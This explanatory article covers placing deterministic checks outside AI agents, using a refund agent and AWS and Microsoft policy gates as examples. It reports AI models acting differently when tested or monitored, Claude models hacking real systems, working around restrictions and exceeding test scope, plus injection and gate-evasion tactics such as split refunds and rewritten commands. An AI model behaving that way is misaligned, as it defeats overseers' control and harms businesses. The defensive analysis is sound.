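Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials, which soon becomes impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by counting failures alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. They also note that the regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, which lets engineers base part of their case on the design.

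The formula also assumes that the retailer planned one test and accepted the outcome. A team that reruns a test until it finds no failures has shown very little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, and keeping measures such as task success and rule compliance separate instead of merging them into one score. If the retailer rewrites its instructions or the vendor changes the model, the old trials tested a different agent from the one now in use.

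### Where the arithmetic fails

All of these calculations treat trials as independent, but real errors tend to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on one try. If its errors fell at random, it would get a question right four times in a row 91.5% of the time (0.978⁴). The measured figure is 97.5%, because nearly all of its errors are on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong.

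Multiplying probabilities, which assumes that runs are independent, therefore makes this model look less consistent than it is. When a test finds no violations, the same assumption makes the agent look safer than it is. If the retailer's 3,000 trials are 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the retailer has only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the violation rate is then about 10%, not 0.1%.

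Repeated errors also affect the same people. If the agent still applies a 90-day window after the retailer has shortened it to 60, it will wrongly approve every otherwise valid request from day 61 to day 90 and handle the rest correctly. Changing models may not help, because different models can share a weakness. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested struggled with the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble.

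Attackers break a different assumption, that test inputs resemble the inputs in use. A violation rate is an average over some mix of requests, and a fraudster will look for the requests on which the agent fails. As OpenAI's paid attackers showed, someone who keeps trying can get through even when almost every attempt fails. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's summary of the institute's findings, reported in December 2025 that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, although the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study, so their results apply to honest shoppers and ordinary faults.

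Repeatability can help an attacker. A message that gets $700 out of a fully repeatable agent will work every time, as long as the rest of the input stays the same. If the agent varies from run to run, the attacker may have to send the message several times before it works again.

The last difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK institute AISI, which tests leading models before their release, lists this as an important limitation of its research on sabotage, since it may make the results less reliable. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI also found in its December 2026 report that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored.

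A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in the prompt would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

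The error can also go in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose or a wrong one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. That may also explain peralice's finding, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. Either way, a rate measured in a test needs checking against what the agent does with real shoppers.

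### Rates and limits

A vendor that tells the retailer "the agent follows your refund limit 99.9% of the time" is promising a rate, which is estimated from a sample and applies to a particular model, set of instructions and mix of requests. If the vendor says "the refund function cannot pay $500 or more", it is promising a limit on what the agent can do, and the evidence is the code. If the code is right and every payment goes through it, the limit holds however a request is worded, however busy the server is, and however many times an attacker tries.

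The difference matters most for rare but expensive failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, a pattern that an average rate doesn't show. Two agents with the same 0.1% violation rate might cost the retailer very different sums if one occasionally refunds $20 too much and the other occasionally refunds $20,000. Limits cap the loss without anyone having to estimate a rate. If code keeps every refund under $500 and stops the agent once it has paid out $10,000 in a day, the retailer can lose at most $10,000 a day in refunds, even if the model gets every decision wrong.

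But a limit of this kind doesn't make the agent's decisions right, since a mistaken refund for an intact kettle is still well under $500. The most anyone can promise is how often the agent will pay the shoppers who deserve a refund and turn away those who don't. Limits can also fail, through a bug, a mistyped setting or a second route to the payment system that nobody closed. Engineers can look for such faults by reading and testing a few lines of code, but they can't check the model's judgement that way.

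The same distinction applies when a retailer reads a vendor's service terms. Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently correct output and exclude the stability of the service that delivers it. A commitment to 99.9% availability means only that requests will nearly always get a response, so the vendor could keep it while the agent got every refund wrong. No one can currently deliver on a promise that the agent will always follow its instructions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that agents will always behave as intended. The retailer would benefit more from notice before the vendor replaces a model, a measured rate with the test that produced it, and a list of the limits that the vendor's code enforces.

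### When a business has to stand by the answer

The retailer may be responsible to the shopper for what its agent says, whatever the agent's vendor promises. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

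In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

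The decision is a limited guide. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. The legal question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate, which is a lower standard than never being wrong. A business that could show sensible testing and a low error rate might have a better defence, although the tribunal did not consider that argument.

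The Air Canada case shows a gap in the refund agent's $500 limit. The chatbot's answer cost the airline money even though the chatbot made no payment itself. Code in the refund function can stop the agent from refunding $700 for a television, but it does not stop the agent from telling the shopper that $700 is on its way.

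## Why should the platform's rules not depend on the model's judgement?

A platform runs agents for many businesses, on models from several makers, and its rules often protect people outside the conversation. For example, the rule limiting the refund agent to the signed-in shopper's records protects every other shopper. Models differ widely in how reliably they follow such rules, so if the platform relied on a sentence in the prompt to enforce this one, the protection would depend on which model each business had picked.

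There is a more general argument, which would apply even if every business used the best model available:

1. A model can make mistakes, and text from other people can mislead it.
2. If the model also applies the rule, whatever leads it to a bad action can lead it to misapply the rule as well.
3. The model can act on the world only through tool calls, which other software carries out.
4. Therefore, if a rule has to hold even when the model is wrong, something that the model cannot persuade should apply it to the tool call.

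Suppose a retailer limits refunds to $500, and a shopper pastes in a fake note from its finance team raising the limit to $1,000. The model treats the note as genuine and proposes a $700 refund. If the harness then uses the model to check the refund, the model compares $700 with $1,000 and approves it. A check written in code rejects the refund because it compares $700 with the real $500 limit and doesn't take the note as input.

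False beliefs have contributed to models attacking real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A rule against attacking real systems would have helped little if the models had to apply it themselves, because they had reason to think they could not reach any. The false belief does not fully explain the attacks, however. When Anthropic edited a transcript to give stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was more likely to do real damage but kept attacking.

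The claim that a model acts only through tool calls is not quite true, because what an agent tells a shopper also has consequences, as Air Canada found. A check on payments does not cover those words, so the argument applies to refunds, emails and changes to records, but not to promises made in a chat. It also assumes that the check has enough information to apply the rule, which is true of a $500 limit but not of the retailer's rule that a complaint must be credible.

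### When a model works around a restriction

A model can also understand a restriction and look for a way past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups such behaviour by Claude into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
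- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Similarly, if the system blocked a refund on a 120-day-old order, a refund agent might issue a gift card for the same amount, using a tool that nobody had thought to restrict.

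Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the cut will last until the company is confident it can control its agents, and that Anthropic considers its alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Anthropic chose to remove the connection even though it has far more influence over Claude's behaviour than any platform or retailer.

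The report is a collection of cases, so it does not show how often Claude behaves this way. Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Placing a check outside the model protects it from persuasion, but the check can still have gaps. In the link-shortening cases, Claude evaded limits that were in a tool, not in a prompt. Anthropic gives few details, but a shortened link redirects to another address, so a check that examines only the link as written can miss where it leads.

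### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force studied a similar problem in computers shared by people with different security clearances. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), explains that existing defences put a barrier around a computer and all its users, which did nothing about a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run programs. The panel wanted the system to limit each program to the data and other programs that an outside authority had approved for the user it was running for. An agent is also a program with legitimate access to the system, and the shopper it runs for may be hostile.

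Anderson called the proposed control a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why a Honeywell system of the time was insecure. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but this check lapsed whenever the operating system was acting for the program, so it was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as part of the check would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

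A language model used as the check has the same problem on a far larger scale. Nobody can read billions of weights and establish that the model will refuse every refund of $500 or more. Testing cannot establish it either. Anderson points out that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, the only valid conclusion is that its security is unknown.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975; page reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017) sets out eight design principles for protecting information, including complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and its designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If the platform confirms a shopper's identity once and a different person then signs in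 on the same device, reusing the old result could expose the first shopper's orders.

Another principle, least privilege, gives each program and user only the privileges they need for the job. An agent that answers questions about delivery times should have no refund tool, so that a fake note can't make it issue a refund. Separation of privilege requires two keys to open a lock, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough. A refund agent behind a gate works this way, since the model has to propose the refund and the gate has to allow it. The model's training still matters because it affects which refunds the model proposes.

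Modern gates do not always meet the 1972 requirements. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) assess a gate that their own company, Pheo, sells to check an agent's commands before they run. They say it only partly meets the requirement to be tamper-proof, because it runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent that can run commands there could edit the settings that turn the gate on. The gate's signed log would reveal later changes to the record but would not stop the agent from disabling the gate.

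### Amazon's statement of the case

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applied this reasoning to agents in May 2026. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an "untrusted actor" because it can confidently invent harmful actions and does not reliably distinguish commands from data. The model needs other software to run its tools, so AWS places the control in that software. Its example is also an online retailer's customer service agent, which might exceed refund limits, discount excluded products or look up one customer's data while serving another.

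AWS rejects two other ways of keeping an agent safe. The first is a hard-coded workflow, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. This removes uncertainty, but AWS says it defeats the purpose of using a language model, which is to adapt. It also leaves some risk, because any step that uses the model's output can still go wrong. The second is to have a person approve the agent's actions. AWS would keep this for critical operations, but thinks relying on it as the main control sacrifices autonomy and leads to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop examining them.

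AWS also prefers its own gateway to checks written into each tool. It accepts that such checks are more robust than prompts, but says they are hard to audit when scattered across many tools and services.

AWS sells the product it argues for and offers no measurements of how often the alternatives fail. A small retailer with one refund tool might find it easier to audit a few lines of code in the refund function than a separate gateway. Those lines would also enforce the refund limit regardless of what the model decides. The argument therefore supports enforcement outside the model, but does not by itself show that a retailer needs a product like AWS's.

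### Degrees of independence

A check is more independent of the agent when the two share less. The least independent check is to ask the same model, in the same conversation, whether its proposed refund follows the rules. The model has the same training and is still reading the messages that misled it. Self-checking can still help, as it did against OpenAI's paid attackers.

The same model is more independent in a fresh context, where it might see only the rule, the order record and the proposed tool call. The shopper's story then can't sway it, unless the agent copied it into the tool call as the reason for the refund. The model still has any weaknesses that came from training. Anthropic used Claude in this way to look for more break-ins like the four it had found. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no other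 case of similar or worse severity, which is reassuring only to the extent that Claude can recognise its own misconduct.

A second model that checks the agent may have different weaknesses from the agent's own model, although models also share some. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a check can handle behaviour that is hard to define in code, but it can also make mistakes. Taneja and Weber kept models out of their gate's decisions because a model there would be "something an attacker could write a payload to argue with". The small language model in their product only writes an explanation after the gate has decided.

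Fixed code doesn't share the agent's training and can't be persuaded, but it can still be wrong. Taneja and Weber rewrote risky commands using eight techniques that didn't change what the commands did. Their gate recognised 52% of the rewrites, averaged across the techniques. It recognised none of the rewrites that downloaded and ran a program in separate commands, because no single command looked dangerous. Similarly, two $350 refunds for one television can get past a limit that checks each refund separately.

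### What code still takes from the model

A check's independence from the model also depends on where its information comes from. In one of AWS's examples, a customer qualifies for a bulk discount by having "Platinum" status and ordering at least 50 items. The status comes from a token issued when the customer signs in. The token carries a cryptographic signature that any alteration would invalidate, so the model can neither invent nor change the status. But the number of items comes from the tool call, which the model writes.

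The refund agent's rules use the same mixture of sources:

| Information | Source | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's identity | Signed token | The check still uses the right identity |
| Refund amount | The model | The amount may be wrong, but it stays under $500 |
| Order date | The retailer's records, or the model if the tool asks it for a date | A wrong date from the model can pass the 90-day check |
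| Reason for the refund | The model, based on the shopper's story | Code cannot tell whether the reason is true |

The model can choose the refund amount without weakening the limit, because the code checks the same number that the retailer pays. An order date is different because it is a claim about a past event. AWS's sample rule for refusing refunds after 90 days reads the order date from the tool call's inputs, which AWS says come from the model. If the model entered last week's date for a year-old order, the request would pass. A safer design would take only the order number from the model, look up the date in the retailer's records, and confirm that the order belongs to the shopper named in the token.

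Even the token shows only which account signed in, not who is typing. Anderson noted the same limitation in the reference monitor, which works only if the system has reliably identified its users.

### If models keep improving

Better models might eventually make outside checks unnecessary. The newest models break rules much less often than older ones, and a good model can spot the pair of $350 refunds that a simple limit misses. A retailer might reasonably question the need for a second system to catch errors that have become rare.

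A lower error rate does not cap the retailer's losses, and a fraudster will look for requests that the model gets wrong. More capable models are also not reliably more restrained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

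These runs are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would misbehave. The task was hacking, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models. Anthropic says that behaviour like the four earlier break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, that the models involved were always trying to solve their exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop.

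But a check that adds little delay can be worth having even if it blocks few actions. Taneja and Weber's gate adds a median of 67.6 milliseconds to each tool call, which a shopper waiting for a reply would hardly notice. Better models help most with rules that code cannot apply, such as those that depend on whether a complaint is credible. The retailer gains almost nothing by removing the code that enforces a rule as simple as the $500 limit.

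### The cost in flexibility

Agents are useful partly because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and a fixed rule can prevent a sensible exception. An honest shopper with a faulty $700 television may deserve a full refund, but the gate will block it.

AWS answers that a gate restricts what an agent may do, but not how it does the job. The refund agent can still look up the purchase, ask for a photograph and offer a repair or replacement, in whatever order suits the conversation. It can also pass the $700 request to a member of staff. If many requests need approval, however, the retailer again faces the approval fatigue that AWS warned about. Taneja and Weber argue that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, which leaves them less protected than if they had never installed it.

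Their solution lets an agent earn the right to take some kinds of action without approval. The number of clean approvals it needs depends on how much risk the business says it will accept. They criticise the common practice of requiring only ten, because ten clean results are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. The 13 most severe of the 33 classes of action that their system recognises always need approval.

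Controls outside the model can also be too broad. For example, cutting off live internet access prevents Anthropic's internal evaluations from fully showing how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it. A platform can block fewer legitimate requests by enforcing a few precise limits in code and leaving the rest to the model, but it will still block some.

### Trusting whoever writes the rules

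Whoever writes the outside rules may be careless or dishonest. Anderson accepted that anyone who designed or maintained the system could insert a hidden way around its controls, so all of them had to be cleared and "of the highest reliability".

Honest people can also make mistakes when they set up controls. In another of AWS's examples, a rule denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator then adds a condition that limits the rule to orders of more than 200 items. This may look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount. AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in ordinary language for a model to translate into code, so the model can misread the description and write the wrong rule. In the break-ins during Anthropic's exercises, a misconfiguration had left open the connection that was supposed to be closed.

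Trusting the rule's author instead of the model is still an improvement if other people can check the author's work. The author writes the rule before the conversation starts, so a shopper can't talk them into an exception. A colleague can read the rule, and AWS's software can compare two versions and report when the new one allows more. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what the system permits and refusing everything else. If the author forgets a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request and someone soon complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed.

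A mistake in a central rule does more damage, though, because it can affect every business that uses the platform, while a wrong limit in one retailer's refund function affects only that retailer. The principle of two keys can help here as well, if the platform requires a second person to approve each rule change before it takes effect.

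## How does a platform check an agent's action before it happens?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built the kind of gate it argues for into AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS released it in full on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gate runs in a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. Agents call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, so every call reaches the gateway in the same format, with a tool name and named arguments.

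### One refund, step by step

The harness first requests a list of tools from the gateway. The gateway evaluates the retailer's rules using the facts it already has, such as who is signed in, and treats the rest as unknown, such as the amount of a refund the model hasn't yet proposed. It omits a tool from the list if the rules wouldn't permit any call to it, whatever the arguments. AWS calls this partial evaluation, and argues that a model can't try to use a tool it hasn't been shown. A model might still guess the tool's name, but the gateway would check that call like any other.

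The refund tool appears in the list because the retailer allows some refunds. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that a tool's presence in the list doesn't guarantee that the gateway will allow any particular call.

Suppose the model proposes a $450 refund on order 12345, the example in AWS's *Policy Overview*. The gateway takes the signed token from the user's login and the model's tool call, and builds an authorization request with four parts:

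- the principal, who is asking (from the token)
- the action, here the refund tool (from the call)
- the resource, which is the gateway itself
- the context, which holds the order number and the amount (from the call)

A policy engine compares this request with the rules. If the rules allow it, the gateway passes the call to the refund tool and returns the result to the model. Otherwise the tool never receives the call, and the model gets an error message.

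These checks cover only tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, such as documents for a model to read, and AWS says the gateway always allows requests for them. A retailer that published its order records as MCP resources would have no policy check on who reads them.

### How Cedar combines rules

AgentCore's rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. In slightly simplified form, the retailer's two numerical limits look like this:

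```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.purchaseDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The `permit` rule allows refunds under $500. The `forbid` rule blocks refunds more than 90 days after the purchase. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, one matching `forbid` is enough to deny a request, however many `permit` rules match. The engine also denies a request that matches no rule.

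The order of Cedar's rules doesn't matter, so an administrator can add a `forbid` anywhere in the list. Cedar has no loops, so every evaluation finishes. It also keeps no state between requests, so the same request always gets the same answer, as long as the current time counts as part of the request.

| Request | `permit`: under $500 | `forbid`: over 90 days | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, 20 days after the order | Matches | No match | Allowed |
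| $620, 20 days after the order | No match | No match | Denied, because nothing permits it |
| $300, 120 days after the order | Matches | Matches | Denied, because `forbid` wins |
| $300, 20 days after the order, on another shopper's order | Matches | No match | Allowed |

The last outcome is wrong, although the engine worked correctly. Neither rule checks whose order it is, and Cedar receives the order number but not the retailer's records. The 120-day refusal also depends on the model supplying the true purchase date.

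A request interceptor can fix both problems. It is a function that the business writes and the gateway runs before the Cedar check. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026) describes using one to add information that the rules need. The retailer's interceptor could look up the order, replace the date the model supplied with the recorded one and add the account that placed the order. A third rule would then forbid the refund if that account differed from the one in the token. In AWS's example, the interceptor also swaps the user's token for credentials that give access to only one tenant's data. With credentials limited to one shopper, the refund tool could not access another shopper's order even if the third rule were missing.

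These checks all require a token that identifies the shopper. In AWS's sample rules, the signed-in user is "John" or "refund-agent". If the retailer's agent used one login for every conversation, the gateway could not distinguish between shoppers.

Even a one-line rule can differ from what its author intended. AWS states a sample requirement as "$500 or less" but implements it as less than 500, so the check rejects a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows.

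### Two refunds of $400

Cedar checks each call separately, so a shopper can still get around the $500 limit by splitting a claim, for example into two $400 refunds on an $800 television. The model might also split the claim on its own to finish the task after the gateway refuses an $800 refund.

In the summer of 2026 AWS introduced temporal policies, whose conditions can refer to what the agent did earlier in the same session. The policies are written in Dogwood, a new open-source language that extends Cedar and accepts every Cedar rule. A sample policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* adds up the transfers from the last five minutes, including the proposed one, and forbids the proposed transfer if the total reaches 3,000. If each transfer is for 1,000, the engine allows two within five minutes and denies the third.

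The retailer could write a similar rule that adds up refunds on the same order and forbids any that brings the total to $500 or more. The first $400 refund passes, and the second is denied because it would bring the total to $800. The rule has to match the order number, because otherwise a shopper who returned two $300 items from different orders in one conversation would be denied the second refund.

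Agents can also send several calls at once. Dogwood's engine records a request event when it authorizes a call and a response event when the tool has finished. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) relays AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has been recorded yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

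Temporal rules can also check an argument against an earlier result. One sample rule lets the agent transfer money only to an account that a lookup tool returned earlier in the session. The retailer could permit refunds only on orders that its order-lookup tool has returned. If that tool shows only the signed-in shopper's orders, the rule would block refunds on other shoppers' orders without needing an interceptor.

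Such rules are harder to write correctly than a comparison with 500. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a worked example for a private bank that is meant to cap a session's trades at $60,000. But the sample code adds up a cost field from price lookups, not from trades, so trades would not count towards the cap. AWS's tools for analysing Cedar rules mathematically do not support temporal conditions, as InfoQ notes, so a business has to find such mistakes by reading and testing the rules.

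### What the engine has to remember

To apply temporal rules, the engine must store each call in a session, including its arguments, result and time, and whether it succeeded. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can cover only the last 24 hours, and an engine can have at most 25 temporal policies.

The business's software chooses when a session begins by sending a session ID with its requests. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. A shopper could then receive $400, open a new chat and receive another $400, because the new session has no history. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a caller who can pick the session ID. If the retailer used one fixed ID per shopper, the total would carry over between chats, but the shopper could still receive more money once the 24 hours were up.

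For this rule, the retailer would do better to put a check in the refund function, which can add up every refund ever paid on an order. Temporal policies are more useful when the relevant events are spread across tools that don't share a database. For example, a rule could stop an agent from sending external messages once it has read a patient's records.

AWS ties each session to the caller's verified identity, so two shoppers who use the same session ID still get separate histories. If the gateway requires no login, the two shoppers share a history, and one's refunds count towards the other's limit. Adding or updating a temporal policy invalidates the sessions in progress. The next call in each session fails, and the new session starts with an empty history, so every running total resets.

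A business that wanted to run Dogwood without AgentCore would have to build this storage itself. InfoQ reports that AWS offers the open-source interpreter for testing, not for production. A production system would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and strict separation between customers' histories.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

Since June 2026, AgentCore's rules have also been able to use the results of AWS's content classifiers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). One sample rule from AWS forbids a call if a classifier is more than 70% confident that the user's message is violent. The comparison with the 70% threshold is deterministic, but the confidence score comes from a model and can be wrong.

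Microsoft relies more on classifiers in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications and agents. *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, which Microsoft published in November 2026, lists four points where a guardrail can check an interaction: the user's message, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final answer. If someone asks a personnel agent to ignore company policy and fetch a colleague's salary, a guardrail could catch the request, the call to the personnel system, the salary data that comes back or the reply.

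Microsoft says classification models check for risks such as violence, prompt attacks and personal information at all four points. A request for a $620 refund exceeds the limit but doesn't fall under these risks, since it need not contain anything violent or private. The nearest category, "task adherence", would also give a classifier's estimate rather than compare the amount with $500. Microsoft still labels guardrails for agents a preview.

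A guardrail assigned to a Foundry agent completely replaces the one on its model. If a retailer set strict controls on the model and then gave the agent a guardrail with fewer controls, it would lose the stricter protection. If the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in user messages and final answers, nothing scans the tool calls for it.

For exact limits, Microsoft offers separate software, the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. Its policy engine accepts rules in Cedar and two other formats, and checks each action before it runs. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), Microsoft says the toolkit provides deterministic enforcement against all ten risks on a widely used list for agents. But according to the same announcement, it uses a "semantic intent classifier" against hijacked goals and a majority vote across models against corrupted memory. Both results depend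 on models, even if a fixed rule then acts on them.

The toolkit also differs from AgentCore in where it runs. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes it as running in the same process as the agent. This avoids a network call but, as with Taneja and Weber's gate, may let the agent tamper with the check. The toolkit can also apply one limit to a whole group of agents. In Siddique's example, three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls to a paid service, and the engine slows them down because the total of 105 exceeds their shared limit of 100. A retailer with several refund agents could use such a limit to cap their combined payments.

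Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing all the agents in an organisation, became generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's security product, Defender, inspects user prompts, tool calls and tool responses, and can block a risky action before it runs. *Runtime Protection for Agents* (Trent) lists the threats Defender looks for, including attempts to evade guardrails and leaks of secrets through tool calls. Recognising these threats takes judgement, so Defender may miss an attack or flag a harmless call. Trent says the protection covers only Microsoft's own tool servers and tools that the business has registered with Agent 365, and advises starting with narrow blocking rules.

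TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for models and tools, also checks at four points. Before a tool runs, the gateway can validate the arguments and apply permission rules written in Cedar, so it could enforce the $500 limit in code. After the tool runs, the gateway can remove secrets and personal data from the result before the agent receives it.

| Platform | Fixed code | Classifier or other model |
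|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Policy | Rules on identity, arguments and session history | Content scores that a rule can use |
| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | The choice of checkpoints and thresholds | Detection of every listed risk |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Policy rules, lists of allowed tools, budgets | Intent classifier, votes across models |
| Microsoft Agent 365 with Defender | Which tools' traffic the check covers | Detection of suspicious activity |
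| TrueFoundry gateway | Argument validation, permission rules | May be needed to find personal data in free text |

### Block, rewrite or ask

Blocking a bad call is the simplest response and the easiest to audit. Rewriting the call lets more work continue. It suits facts the model should never have supplied, such as the purchase date, and secrets it doesn't need to see. It works much less well for refund amounts. If a gateway quietly changed $620 to $499, the refund would stay within the limit, but the agent might tell the shopper to expect $620.

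Some products cannot rewrite an agent's proposed tool call. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little programming, can send each proposed call to an outside security service for approval. According to Pangea, which sells such a service, Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole call. If a business selects a rule that would alter the call, such as one that masks card numbers, the service reports the problem and lets the call through with the numbers unmasked.

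A platform can also ask a person to approve an action, and temporal policies can enforce the decision. In a sample from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. The retailer could likewise allow a $620 refund only after an approval for that order and amount. AWS also shows how to make each approval valid for only one use.

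The rule has to read the approval from a source that the agent doesn't control. The share-sale sample reads it from the approval tool's output. AWS's private-banking example reads it from the tool's input, which the model writes if the agent can call that tool, so the agent could approve its own trade. According to AWS, the language counts events, not distinct people, so requiring two approvals doesn't ensure that two people gave them.

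### What the agent learns from a refusal

When AgentCore denies the $620 refund, the model receives an error stating that policy did not allow the call and that no rule applied to it. The conversation continues, so the agent can explain the refusal and offer to pass the request to staff. The error doesn't mention the $500 limit, so an agent that doesn't otherwise know it might try $600, then $550, until a call succeeds. Including the limit in the error would avoid these retries, but it would also give a manipulated agent the exact amount to stay under.

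Copilot Studio is stricter. Microsoft says that if the outside service blocks a call, the agent immediately stops processing and tells the user that the message was blocked. An agent under attack then can't try another way to carry out the action. But a shopper who asked for a $620 refund and a new delivery address in the same message might get neither.

AgentCore customers can choose something in between. In another sample from AWS, a denied account lookup blocks all transfers in that session for three minutes. A retailer could pause refunds after one is denied, which would slow repeated guesses but inconvenience some honest shoppers.

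### When the check itself breaks

When a gate breaks, it can fail closed, blocking all calls until it works again, or fail open, letting them through unchecked. AgentCore fails closed in at least one common case. AWS says that if the gateway lacks permission to consult the policy engine, it denies every tool call, including those the rules permit. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno describes running into a fault of this kind and getting an error that differed from an ordinary refusal. A harness can use that difference to tell the shopper to try again later instead of saying the refund isn't allowed.

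Copilot Studio's outside check originally failed open. According to Microsoft, if the service didn't respond within one second, the agent treated the action as approved and continued. An attacker who could slow the service down could therefore have got an action through without deceiving it. Pangea describes a newer arrangement in which a timeout triggers whatever error behaviour the business has configured, so a retailer would need to check that setting before relying on the service.

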